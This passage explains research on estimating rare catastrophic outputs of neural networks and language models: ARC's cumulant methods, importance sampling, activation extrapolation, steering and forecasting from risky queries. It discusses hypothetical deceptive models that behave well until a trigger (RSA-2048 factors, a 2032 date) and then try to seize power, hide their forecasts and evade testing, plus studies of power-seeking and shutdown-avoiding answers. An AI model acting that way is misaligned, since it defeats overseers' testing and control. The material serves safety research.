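In the test closest to low probability estimation, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They used the factorized algorithm with K = 3 on networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, including the one with the threshold. They grouped the results from 205 random seeds by true probability into seven bands, each covering a factor of ten.

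The algorithm used about as much compute as running 5,695 random samples, which is too few to reliably estimate probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. For events 100 times rarer, or roughly two in a million, the algorithm's typical error was under 30% of the true probability. Sampling's typical error there is about 1,000%, because most sets of 5,695 samples contain no such event, and the occasional set that contains one overestimates the probability by a factor of 100. Reducing this error to 30% would take over six million samples.

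The researchers also compared the algorithm with three other baselines:

- **Gaussian extrapolation:** use samples to estimate the mean and variance of each input to the threshold, then assume a Gaussian.
- **Cumulant extrapolation:** use samples to estimate the third-order cumulant as well, then apply the Hermite expansion at the threshold.
- **Zero:** always answer that the event never happens, which gives an error of 100%.

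For events rarer than 1 in 5,700, cumulant propagation did best, followed by cumulant extrapolation, Gaussian extrapolation, always answering zero, and plain sampling. Replacing the sampled means and variances with propagated ones made little difference to Gaussian extrapolation, so most of its error came from ignoring higher-order cumulants. Cumulant propagation kept its lead until probabilities fell to about two in 100 million. At the lowest probabilities, no method was much better than answering zero.

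The sum of 100 independent ReLU outputs, with its skewness of 0.164, shows both the benefit of the third order and its limits. With s for the skewness and φ now for the standard bell curve, the third-order correction to the chance of exceeding t standard deviations is

(s/6)(t² − 1)φ(t).

At three standard deviations, the Gaussian estimate is 0.00135. The correction raises it to 0.0023, close to the true value of about 0.0024. At 4.46 standard deviations, the correction raises the estimate from 4 × 10^(−6) to 1.4 × 10^(−5), but the true value is about 2.5 × 10^(−5). Further out, the omitted orders matter more and more.

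The baselines did not include importance sampling, an obvious alternative that is easy to set up when the inputs are Gaussian. The test therefore shows an advantage over plain sampling and simple extrapolation, but not over the best available methods. The event was also simple, a single number crossing a threshold, and even the rarest cases that the algorithm estimated well had probabilities far above one in a trillion.

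### Mechanistic distillation

The estimates change smoothly with the weights, so one can train a network by adjusting its weights to lower an estimated loss. The researchers tried this with distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher, here one with random weights. Both networks had 16 inputs, 16 outputs and four hidden layers, which were of width 16 in the teacher and 8 in the student.

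The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs. To estimate it, the team treated the two networks as one larger network that receives the same input twice, with no connections between the halves. Covariance propagation then gives the means, variances and covariances of the outputs. For a teacher output A and the matching student output B, these determine the loss:

average of (A − B)² = (mean of A − mean of B)² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

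The team compared this with ordinary training on batches of 36 random inputs, which used about the same amount of computation per step. After 256 steps, mechanistic distillation had worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

Wu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The first is that their accuracy guarantees apply only to random networks, and training makes the student less random. The second is that a mechanistic estimate has no random error but may be wrong in the same direction at every step. Estimates from random inputs are right on average, so their errors tend to cancel over many steps.

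### What depends on random weights

Random weights justify almost every shortcut in the algorithm. They make each unit's input nearly Gaussian, keep most correlations small, and let one number stand in for all the paired cumulants of the next order. The theorems also bound only the average error over random networks, so they give no error bound for a network that somebody has chosen for a particular property. ARC acknowledges that specific higher-order departures from a Gaussian could matter much more in a trained network.

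For example, any two of the 31 bits built from five coin tosses are independent, yet all 31 equal 1 together 1 time in 32. If a unit adds up the bits with equal weights, that outcome puts its total 5.6 standard deviations above the mean. If each weight is instead +1 or −1 at random, the bits mostly cancel, and the same outcome typically moves the total by only about one standard deviation. An estimator that ignores how all 31 bits vary together will usually lose little accuracy with random weights, but with equal weights it will miss an event that occurs 3% of the time. Training could produce equal weights if they lowered the loss.

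## Experiments on the rare outputs of language models

Cumulant propagation beat random sampling on random networks with Gaussian inputs, but ARC is worried about trained models that read text. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) was the first to directly compare, on trained language models, methods that search for inputs that produce the rare output with methods that extrapolate from a model's internals.

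### The task

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score called a logit for each token in its vocabulary, and Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit as the output. Given a target token t and an input distribution, the task is to estimate the probability that the model outputs t on an input drawn from that distribution. Each input always gives the same output, so the only randomness is in which input is drawn.

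The experiments used three small transformers (the type of network behind today's chatbots) trained on web text and Python code. They had one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Each of the eight input distributions draws every token independently of the others. One produces random hexadecimal characters, another English words in random order, and a third puts random capitals and punctuation after "He screamed:" or "She screamed:".

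To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was allowed 2^16 (65,536) runs of the model. In that many runs, plain sampling would produce even the most common target less than once on average.

### Importance sampling: looking for inputs

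Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution q, under which the target t is common, and weights them to correct for the change of distribution. If p is the original distribution, an input x that produces t counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, and an input that doesn't produce t counts as 0. The estimate is the average of these values over all the samples.

Suppose a model outputs t only when the input starts with one particular token, which has probability 10^(−6) under p. If q gives that token probability 1/2, about half the samples produce t, and each of those counts as 10^(−6)/(1/2) = 2 × 10^(−6). The average over all samples is close to 10^(−6), with a typical error of 10% for a hundred samples.

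q may give too little probability to another way of producing t. Suppose a second opening token also leads to t and is four times as common as the first under p, but q gives it a probability of only one in a billion. Almost every run of the method will then give an estimate of one in a million, when the true probability is five in a million. The estimate is still correct on average, because the second token turns up about once in a billion samples and counts as 4,000 when it does, but this doesn't help someone who runs the method once.

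The first of Wu and Hilton's two versions, independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS), builds q as follows:

1. Start with q equal to p and draw a batch of inputs.
2. For each position in the input, use the gradient of t's logit to predict how much each possible token there would raise that logit. Average these predictions over the batch and, with decreasing weight, over earlier batches.
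3. Multiply each token's original probability by exp(s/T), where s is its average score and T is a temperature that controls how strongly q favours high scores. Rescale so that the probabilities at each position add up to 1.
4. Draw a new batch from this q and repeat. The final answer is the average of the estimates from all the batches.

ITGIS scores each position separately, so it can miss a target that has the highest logit only when, say, the last two tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) instead scores whole inputs, making q(x) proportional to p(x) × exp(M_t(x)/T), where M_t(x) is the logit of t. This distribution can't be sampled directly, so MHIS takes a random walk through the inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that ensures the walk visits each input in proportion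 to q in the long run. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from an attack that searches for prompts that break a chatbot's safeguards.

Both versions have to find an input that produces t. If none of the samples does, the estimate is zero.

### Activation extrapolation: recombining what the samples show

Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to sampled activations or logits and uses it to estimate the probability of the rare event. The simpler of its two versions, Gaussian logit difference, records how far token t's logit falls below the highest logit on each sampled input. It then fits a Gaussian to these gaps and estimates how often the gap would reach zero.

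Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) uses the vector of activations just before the model's last step, which converts them into logits. Token t wins whenever this vector lies in a certain region S. QLD works like this:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the n vectors.
2. Shift and rescale the space so that the vectors have mean zero, the same variance in every direction, and no correlation between perpendicular directions.
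3. Find the shortest vector in S and call its direction d. If the activations were Gaussian, this would be the likeliest vector that makes the model output t.
4. Split each recorded vector into a part a along d and a part b across it.
5. Combine every a with every b to make n² artificial vectors, and report the fraction that lie in S.

This constructed example has four inputs and two dimensions, and it leaves out the rescaling. Token t scores higher than one of its two competing tokens if a + b is above 1.5, and higher than the other if a − b is above 1.5.

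| Input | a | b | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 | −2 | 4 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −3 | 1 | −2 | −4 |

None of the four inputs produces t, so plain sampling estimates its probability as zero. Recombining the parts gives 16 artificial vectors, and two of them give t a higher logit than both rivals. One combines a = 3 from input 1 with b = 0 from input 3, and the other combines the same a with b = 1 from input 4. QLD therefore estimates the probability as 2/16, or 12.5%.

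With 65,536 real vectors, the same method gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to detect an event with a probability of one in a billion. It doesn't need an input that produces t. It sorts the values of a so that it can count quickly without checking every pair.

QLD assumes that a and b are independent, but its construction guarantees only that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. In the example, a and b have zero correlation, but a might reach 3 only on inputs where b is at least 2. The model would then never output t, and the 12.5% estimate would come entirely from combinations of a and b that no input can produce.

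Recombination also helps little unless both parts affect the outcome. If a alone decided whether t was the output, the n² artificial vectors would still contain only n values of a, and the smallest estimate above zero would be 1/n, as in plain sampling.

### The ranking and two readings of it

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate e, it is

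p/e − ln(p/e) − 1.

An exact estimate has a loss of 0, one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and several methods often returned zero. The researchers therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a three-parameter formula, which among other things added a small constant. They fitted the parameters separately for each method and input distribution by minimising the loss against the true probabilities, and tested the estimate for each token using parameters fitted to the other tokens.

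On average over the eight distributions, both importance sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD beat the Gaussian baseline. The Gaussian baseline did barely better than giving the same well-chosen estimate for every token. That constant estimate represents plain sampling, which would return zero for nearly every target. ITGIS did better than MHIS on the smaller models and worse on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. The methods ranked the same when the researchers scored them by squared error in log-probability.

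On real trained networks, extrapolating from activations did worse than looking for inputs, which can be read as a negative result for methods based on internals. But QLD is a poor example of the methods ARC hopes to build. It uses only the last layer and assumes that unseen activations are recombinations of seen ones, so it isn't a mechanistic estimate in ARC's sense.

In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post on the same experiments, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes QLD as an early proof of concept and says it remains more interested in activation extrapolation. ARC argues that importance sampling must fail when nobody can find an input that triggers the event, as with a hash function, but that an estimate based on internals might still succeed. The benchmark couldn't test this because brute-force search could find every target. Even the rarest should have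 appeared about four times in the 4.3 billion random inputs. ARC also concedes that its importance sampling methods were fairly simple and that more advanced ones might have done better, which would have widened the gap.

### The same benchmark with different scoring

The ranking depended on the scoring. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, objected that the adjustment formula requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have for a real rare event. The adjustment especially helps methods that often return zero, because it replaces the zeros with a sensible small number. Parulekar and Liu reran the benchmark without the adjustment. They also improved QLD's results by fixing a bug that made its search for the shortest vector reject some valid candidates.

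Their loss measures the error by going along every probability t between the truth p and the estimate e and adding up the distance |t − p| multiplied by (t + ε)^(−α). It then multiplies the total by p^(α−2), so that being wrong by a given factor costs about the same for rare and very rare events. The tiny number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. Raising α makes underestimates more expensive, and at α = 1.5 an estimate that is ten times too low costs about as much as one that is ten times too high. These are the average losses at that setting, where lower is better:

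| Model | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |

QLD now beats both importance sampling methods at every model size. It loses to ITGIS in two of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution, and to MHIS in none.

Under this formula, the penalty is about 16 for an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 100, about 59 for a factor of 1,000, and about 1,000 for an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-million token. Importance sampling scores badly largely because it returns many zeros, which the earlier adjustment had hidden. QLD's averages are also unimpressive. Depending on the model, they match what it would score if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 650 to 1,300, though a few very bad estimates could produce the same average. The new scoring seems fairer for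 safety decisions, because low probability estimation is supposed to prevent estimates of zero that only mean "nothing found".

QLD mostly errs by overestimating, especially for the rarest tokens. Assuming independence has the opposite effect in a product of correlated features, where it makes a catastrophe look too unlikely. In QLD, the assumption creates combinations of activations that the model rarely or never produces. Parulekar and Liu attribute this to activations that are occasionally extreme, a pattern that rescaling doesn't remove.

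The last column of the table is their own method, gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting (GA-AMLS). It starts with 2,000 activation vectors and measures the gap between t's logit and the highest logit of any other token. It keeps the 40% of vectors with the smallest gaps, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves the copies at random without letting any gap grow past the cutoff. It repeats this until t has the highest logit. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each round, so at 40% per round, a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds.

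The researchers drew the random moves from a distribution fitted to real activations, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. This distribution still treats the rescaled dimensions as independent, and the moves can end at activations that no text would produce. The method also uses more compute than QLD. At 900 moves per vector per round, it evaluates the model's last step about 40 million times for the rarest targets, so the comparison in which it had lower losses did not give both methods equal compute.

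At α = 2, which penalizes underestimates much more heavily, QLD does better than GA-AMLS at every model size. On the one-layer model, QLD's tendency to overestimate keeps its average loss to 7.9, compared with 670 for GA-AMLS. Importance sampling does much worse than both. The choice between the extrapolation methods therefore depends on whether a false alarm or a missed danger would be worse.

### Harmful answers to a fixed query

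Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 answers per query and found low but nonzero rates of harmful answers. They also developed a way to measure such rates with less compute. Each rate is a probability over a model's random answers to one fixed query rather than over inputs.

The researchers use importance sampling, with an unsafe copy of the model as q. They make the copy by activation steering, in which they take the difference between the model's average activations on safe and unsafe examples, scale it, and add it to the model's activations while it writes. They can compute the exact probability of any answer x under both the original model and the copy, which gives the weight p(x)/q(x).

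If the steering is too strong, the unsafe copy may give many harmful answers in words that the original would almost never use, which makes the weights erratic. The team keeps the two versions close by mixing in the original's probabilities at each token and by switching to the original after the first few tokens. They chose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point using a tenth of the queries, then applied the same settings to all of them.

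Across five models, estimates from 1,000 steered answers generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. The researchers say that 500 steered answers are enough to estimate a rate of about one in 10,000. At that rate, a sample of 500 ordinary answers would include a harmful answer only about 5% of the time.

The check on these estimates is weakest for the rarest events. If harmful answers occur at a rate of one in 10,000, a reference set of 10,000 answers contains one on average, and about 37% of such sets contain none. The comparison leaves out queries with no harmful answers in the reference set, so the remaining reference rates tend to be too high. Rates far below one in 10,000 have no direct check.

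For example, the method estimated a 5 × 10^(−12) chance that Phi-4, a model from Microsoft, would answer one query about belittling people for their gender. When another model reworded the query without trying to trick Phi-4, the estimate rose to 1.5 × 10^(−3), about 300 million times higher. The rate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond to the same request in other words. Ordinary sampling on the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers at about the predicted rates, which supports the high estimates but not the low ones.

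This method gives an estimate of zero unless the steered copy produces at least one answer that the automated judge labels harmful. The estimate also leaves out any kind of harmful answer that the original model can give but steering doesn't bring out, just as q left out the second opening token.

Two other methods from 2026 do not need an unsafe copy of the model. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a random walk through whole passages of text that favours those with an unusual value of the property being measured. Their experiments mainly concern the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories, not safety failures. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but use more of their computation on partial answers that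 seem likely to end in the rare event. In weighted ensemble methods, the copies of a partial answer share its weight, so the extra sampling does not inflate the estimate. Liu, Didier and colleagues report that their method is more efficient and reliable than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models. Both methods still depend on reaching examples of the event.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

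Jones and colleagues treat both the queries and the answers as random. They call the chance that a given query produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. A developer who has tested a few hundred queries wants to know the highest elicitation probability among the next 100,000.

They base their forecast on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score should approach a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to higher scores.

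Every tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies ln p for the riskiest query by the same factor. Suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^(−6), and the top query in 1,000 has 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is 10^(−2.7), or about 0.2%, for the top query in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the top query in 100,000.

The team generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four Claude models, they used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits one bell curve to all the scores. The team's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, so the other 28% missed by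 at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Their method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

In these tests, the bad behaviour was one particular sentence of harmful instructions. The researchers could calculate its probability directly from the model without having the model produce it, but they had to write the sentence in advance. The calculation leaves out the many other ways a model can give the same instructions.

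A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to real use. The team sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. This version does need bad outputs, because a query with no harmful answers has an estimated rate of zero and can't be used to fit the line. It also takes far more computation. Importance sampling could reduce this, and Angell and colleagues propose their own method for doing so.

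The forecasts also worked when nobody was trying to misuse the model. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet standing instructions to act in different roles, such as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself. They forecast the highest probability that the model would choose the misaligned option with an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A model's answers to such questions may not match what it does when it can act freely.

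The tests extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would require six. The forecasts also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test set. Developers can approximate that distribution with past usage or a small beta test, but attackers may adapt their queries to the model after its release.

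## What must be known about the inputs

An estimate based on the weights depends on the input distribution just as much as a forecast from tested queries does. Someone who understood a network perfectly could work out what it does on any given input, but would still need to know how often each input occurs:

P(C(M(x)) = 1) = the sum, over all inputs x, of D(x) × C(M(x)).

The weights of the model and the detector determine C(M(x)), whether the model's output on input x is flagged as catastrophic, but not D(x), the probability of that input. Two companies could run identical copies of a model and see very different rates of catastrophe because their customers enter different prompts.

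### Three rare properties

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, later criticized its plans in a series of posts that begins with *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). He gives the example of a model that acts catastrophically on prompts that are at once extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. The testers can run only 10,000 prompts, and each property appears in two of them. They need to know how often all three occur together.

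If the three properties are independent, the probability of a catastrophe on a given prompt is (2/10,000)^3 = 8 × 10^(−12). At a billion prompts a day, that means one catastrophe about every four months. If the same prompts always have all three properties, the probability is 2 × 10^(−4), or 200,000 catastrophes a day. The two answers differ by a factor of 25 million, although the weights are the same. If the properties exclude one another, the rate is zero.

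The 10,000 prompts help only a little. If the properties always coincided, the testers would already have seen two catastrophes. But suppose one prompt in 100,000 is an abusive rant with all three properties. Such rants would make up only 5% of the prompts with each property, and the sample would have a 90% chance of containing none. The true rate of catastrophes would still be at least 10^(−5), more than a million times the independence estimate.

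Multiplying the separate rates of the three properties underestimates how often they occur together, because they share a cause. The same happens with correlated features inside a network, but here the cause is the way people write. The network may detect each property separately, in which case nothing in its weights would show that the three go together.

### As well as the model knows

According to Matolcsi, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that nobody can estimate such a rate precisely from the weights, but replies that the estimate only has to account for the inputs as well as the model does. If the model has learned that unkind prompts are often untrue, its weights must represent that correlation somewhere, and a good explanation of the model should include it. ARC's post on tail risk states the goal in terms of deception, saying that whenever an AI system has information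 that it will encounter a catastrophic input in future, the estimate should incorporate that information.

This standard suits deliberate catastrophes better than accidents, because an accident can result from a coincidence that the model had no way of anticipating, whereas a plan can't rely on one. Matolcsi mentions Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that became hostile to some of its users in 2023. A model like this probably contains no information about how often people will provoke it, so an estimate that reflected only the information in the model would be little use to its owners. Matolcsi thinks very rare outbursts are tolerable in most products, but perhaps not in an AI that controls critical infrastructure or a military unit.

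It is also unclear what it means for a model to know something about its inputs. It could mean that the weights encode a correlation, even if the model could not report it when asked. For example, if insults and false claims often appear together in the training text, a model that predicts text well should assign a higher probability to a false claim after an insult. An estimator could in principle find this dependence in the weights. But training encodes a correlation only if doing so improves the model's performance, and a link between properties that each occur in 2 prompts out of 10,000 affects very few predictions. The model may never learn it, and the estimator would then have no basis for revising its estimate of 8 × 10^(−12).

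ARC's researchers have also talked about "what gradient descent knows". Gradient descent is the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, and the phrase refers roughly to probabilities implicit in whatever made the model perform well. Matolcsi writes that he spent a year trying to understand this idea and still can't explain it. He tests it by asking how likely ChatGPT is, when given ten random words from an English dictionary, to write at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you".

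Here we know the input distribution exactly, but a story could reach that ending in a huge number of unlikely ways. Matolcsi thinks estimating their total probability is clearly impossible, and he can't say what information gradient descent would have about it either. If the chatbot can search the web as it writes, this probability also depends on what the web contains, so knowing the distribution of prompts is no longer enough.

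A 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by someone who had recently returned to ARC, makes the idea more precise. A model learns about its environment by lowering its training loss, a measure of how badly it performs. An estimator that learned enough about the environment to predict this loss should therefore have at least all the information the model could have learned. Researchers could check this by comparing the predicted loss with the real one.

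This version covers what training teaches a model, but a capable model may draw new conclusions while it runs. ARC's example is a model that predicts the future using "arcane sociological principles". An estimator that had learned the same facts as the model would still have to draw the same conclusions from them.

Matolcsi finds the phrase easier to understand as referring to a deceptive model's own forecast. A model waiting for a signal to act presumably has an explicit or implicit estimate of how likely that signal is. If developers could extract this estimate, they would have what they need. But the model has reason to conceal it, and Matolcsi argues that extracting a hidden probability is no different from extracting a hidden belief about the colour of a ball. That is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which low probability estimation was supposed to help solve. He adds that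 passing distributions through the layers seems irrelevant to finding the forecast, because it is in the activations of the one run in which the model makes its plan.

ARC's plan is circular if the estimate depends on extracting the model's forecast. ARC describes this part of the problem as very related to eliciting latent knowledge. The estimator could avoid the circularity by getting the facts independently. Winer describes an "epistemically competitive" overseer that would do this during training, so that whenever the model learned something, the estimator would receive it too. For instance, if the model learned that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer, the estimator could recognise that a plan to use them would be catastrophic. Nobody has yet built such an overseer, even for a small model.

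### When the inputs change

Even a perfect estimate can become useless if the inputs change between testing and use (distribution shift). Hilton considers this the main reason to care about tiny probabilities.

If no input is more than k times as common in use as it is under D, the rate of catastrophe in use is at most k times the rate under D. Testers can limit k by choosing a wide D that includes many kinds of input. If one-millionth of D consists of inputs distributed exactly as they will be in real use, k is at most a million. To show that the rate in use is below one in a billion, testers would then have to show that the rate under D is below 10^(−15). Sampling can't measure such a low rate, so a wide D is useful only with a method that can estimate very small probabilities.

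ARC's post on tail risk offers some rough ideas for building wider distributions. The simplest is to add noise to the training inputs. With enough noise, every input has some chance of appearing, including every catastrophic one. But most of these inputs are nonsense. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a uniform distribution over 20-token prompts gives each prompt a probability of about 10^(−94). The catastrophic inputs that contribute to the estimate may look nothing like those that arise in practice. ARC suggests that making a model safer on random inputs might still make it somewhat safer in use.

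Treating a red team as a distribution should produce more realistic inputs. The team might use another AI system to modify training examples, or try to write catastrophic inputs from scratch.

Hilton explains how such an estimate might expose a model that waits until 2032 to misbehave. The red team can't write a convincing newspaper from that year because it doesn't know, for example, who will be president, but it can fill in the name and other unknown details at random. Suppose the model checks three details, and the red team picks each one independently from 1,000 possibilities. Only one newspaper in a billion would pass all three checks, so a million attempts would almost certainly fail. An estimator might instead identify three neurons that each check one detail, and determine that the model misbehaves when all three are active. Multiplying the neurons' activation rates gives (1/1,000)^3,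 or one in a billion.

Multiplying the probabilities is safe here because the red team chose the details independently. The result shows that the model contains a harmful branch, which developers could then try to remove. It does not measure how often the model will misbehave in 2032, when all three details will be correct in real newspapers.

Someone at Hilton's talk asked why the probability of catastrophe on an ordinary distribution should be informative about a more adversarial one. Hilton replied that every kind of adversarial training requires people to come up with plausible situations, but he wasn't sure that this fully answered the question. Matolcsi, who is more doubtful, thinks it is very hard to describe a complex distribution in which every sample is realistic, and even harder to predict that a model might misbehave on it when nobody can identify an input that would make it do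 so.

### Waiting for the factors of RSA-2048

Even a skilled red team with a perfect estimator would miss some triggers. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. Anyone given the primes can check them by multiplying, but finding them is far beyond ordinary computers. Matolcsi recalls an old example of Christiano's in which a model behaves well until it sees these two primes, and then attempts to seize power. One day people will have enough computing power to find the primes, and the model will detect them in its input.

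A red team could fill its prompts with random primes of the right size, but the chance that any one of them is a factor of RSA-2048 is below 10^(−300). Even a perfect estimate for these prompts would therefore be almost zero and practically useless for telling this model from a safe one. The bound on distribution shift doesn't help either, because once somebody publishes the factors, prompts that contain them could become more than 10^300 times as common as in the red team's distribution.

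An estimator with as much information as the model would account for the chance that somebody will eventually factor the number. But the red team would also need to know that this event would change the model's behavior, which again means discovering the model's trigger.

As a partial answer, Hilton suggests defining a distribution by a condition, without producing any examples from it. Testers could ask about "inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros", and an estimator might be able to reason about these inputs even though nobody can write one down. Testers could also ask about prompts that contain the factors of RSA-2048. The estimator would assume that the model's multiplication check succeeds and work out what happens next.

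This requires testers to guess the right condition or find the check inside the network. They can't assume that every check gives its rare result, because some checks, like the one in Read's example, can never fail.

Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledges the RSA-2048 problem and expects to need more sophisticated versions of low probability estimation, but he knows of no proposed solution. He points out that mechanistic anomaly detection avoids this difficulty. A monitor would examine a prompt containing the factors when it arrived, so nobody would have to include that prompt in a distribution beforehand.

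### Learning the inputs from samples

Testers have to measure how often people ask for help with homework rather than relationships, because they can't work this out from the model's weights. Relying on such measurements seems to conflict with ARC's rule against assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, but Winer applies that rule only to the model. Training has optimised the model's weights to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, while nothing has optimised the natural world to do so. He therefore considers it safe to learn about the source of the inputs from samples, as long as the analysis of the model is mechanistic.

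Testers also need a prior, meaning an assumption about what kinds of input distribution are possible and how likely each one is. In Winer's simplest case, the input x is a single number from a Gaussian with a known standard deviation σ and an unknown mean. The testers have T samples of x and want the average of some function f(x). They proceed in two steps:

1. Average the T samples to estimate the mean.
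2. Calculate the average of f over a Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation σ, using the structure of f instead of running it on the samples.

The estimated mean is typically wrong by σ/√T. A small error δ in the mean changes the average of f by about δ × Cov(x, f(x))/σ². For large T, the mean squared error is therefore about

ρ² × Var(f(x))/T,

where ρ is the correlation between x and f(x). Running f on every sample and averaging the results has a mean squared error of Var(f(x))/T. Both errors fall in proportion to 1/T, but since ρ² is at most 1, inferring the mean never does worse than sampling when T is large.

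For rare events the difference can be very large. Suppose σ is 1, the true mean is 0, and a catastrophe occurs when x exceeds 3, which has probability 0.00135. With 10,000 samples, estimating this probability by counting catastrophes gives a typical relative error of 27%, compared with 3% for inferring the mean and calculating the probability from it. If the threshold is 6, the probability is about one in a billion. Counting will then almost certainly give an estimate of zero, while inferring the mean still gives a typical relative error of about 6%.

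This accuracy depends on the inputs being Gaussian. Suppose that one input in 100,000 instead comes from a second source, a Gaussian centred on 6. Half of the inputs from that source exceed 6, so the true rate is about 5 × 10^(−6), roughly 5,000 times the estimate. About 90% of the time, a set of 10,000 samples would contain no input from the second source and would look Gaussian. Testers could therefore miss the second source even if nobody were hiding it, and the same is true of the abusive rants in Matolcsi's example.

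Winer's distinction between nature and the model also has exceptions. He mentions one, data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data. Users who try to break a model's safeguards also choose their inputs to exploit it. An AI agent that works for hours reads its own notes and the output of other AI systems, which come from weights that training has optimised. Hilton accepts that, in practice, an estimator would have to follow a model through many steps, including any programs it runs.

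### Which facts to take for granted

If testers may learn some facts from samples, they need a way to decide which ones. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi considers why GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama". That the names go together is a fact about the training text, which he calls an empirical regularity, and nothing inside the network explains it. But "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" is also a regularity. If testers accepted it as a basic fact, they would be assuming what they had set out to check.

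The 2026 comment on his post replies that an estimator should prefer simple facts. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" is simple because a model needs only a tiny set of parameters to represent it. The claim that a particular model always behaves well is short in English, but stating it precisely means specifying the whole model, so it is about as complicated as the model. The aim is to collect a very large number of simple facts about the data, take them as given, and derive the model's behaviour from them.

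The comment also says that ARC now wants to take fewer facts for granted than it did in 2025. It thought then that an estimator might have to take for granted even the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. It now thinks that everything in a purely computational setting has an explanation, including how much a model's chances of winning fall when it loses its queen against a given opponent. The estimator would learn facts from samples only when data come from an unknown source.

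This makes the division clearer, but the approach is still a plan. ARC has not shown that it can derive a trained model's behaviour from simple facts about the model's data, and it has set this work aside until it can explain networks in purely computational settings. According to the comment, testing the approach should then be fairly quick.

### From Gaussians to text

Real text can't be described by a simple formula with one unknown mean. Winer suggests that a prior could instead describe inputs as the output of a diffusion model, a type of network that turns random noise into realistic data. Testers could also train a network to generate realistic prompts from Gaussian noise and use the distribution of its outputs as D. The probability of catastrophe would then be precisely defined, since every part of the calculation would be a known program.

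In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one participant objected that relying on a generator "passes the buck", because the generator would also have learned from real data and somebody would have to explain how it works too. Another replied that explaining the generator during training might take little extra work, but agreed that it would raise the same difficulties with learned facts. A generator might also fail to reproduce rare combinations of properties that were missing from its training data, and the estimate would then leave them out.

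An ARC researcher in the same discussion at first hoped to postpone the question of learned facts. The researcher then conceded that no realistic use in alignment can avoid it, because any model that might be dangerous will have learned from real data. In June 2026 Winer wrote that ARC had spent very little time on real input distributions. He also said that ARC hadn't known how to approach the problem until recently, but had now reduced it to a series of specific technical questions.

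Neither Wu and Hilton's experiments nor ARC's work on wide random networks tested this, because the researchers chose the input distributions themselves.

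## Trained networks, and training against the estimate

Any model capable of causing a catastrophe will have been trained, but ARC's best estimates so far are for networks with random weights. Its plan for moving from random to trained networks relies on the matching sampling principle, which it states in two main forms.

### The matching sampling principle

In the average-case form, which Winer uses, every architecture and degree of precision should have a mechanistic estimator that matches the accuracy of sampling, on average over random weights, without using more compute. Cumulant propagation achieves this for wide random networks of fixed depth.

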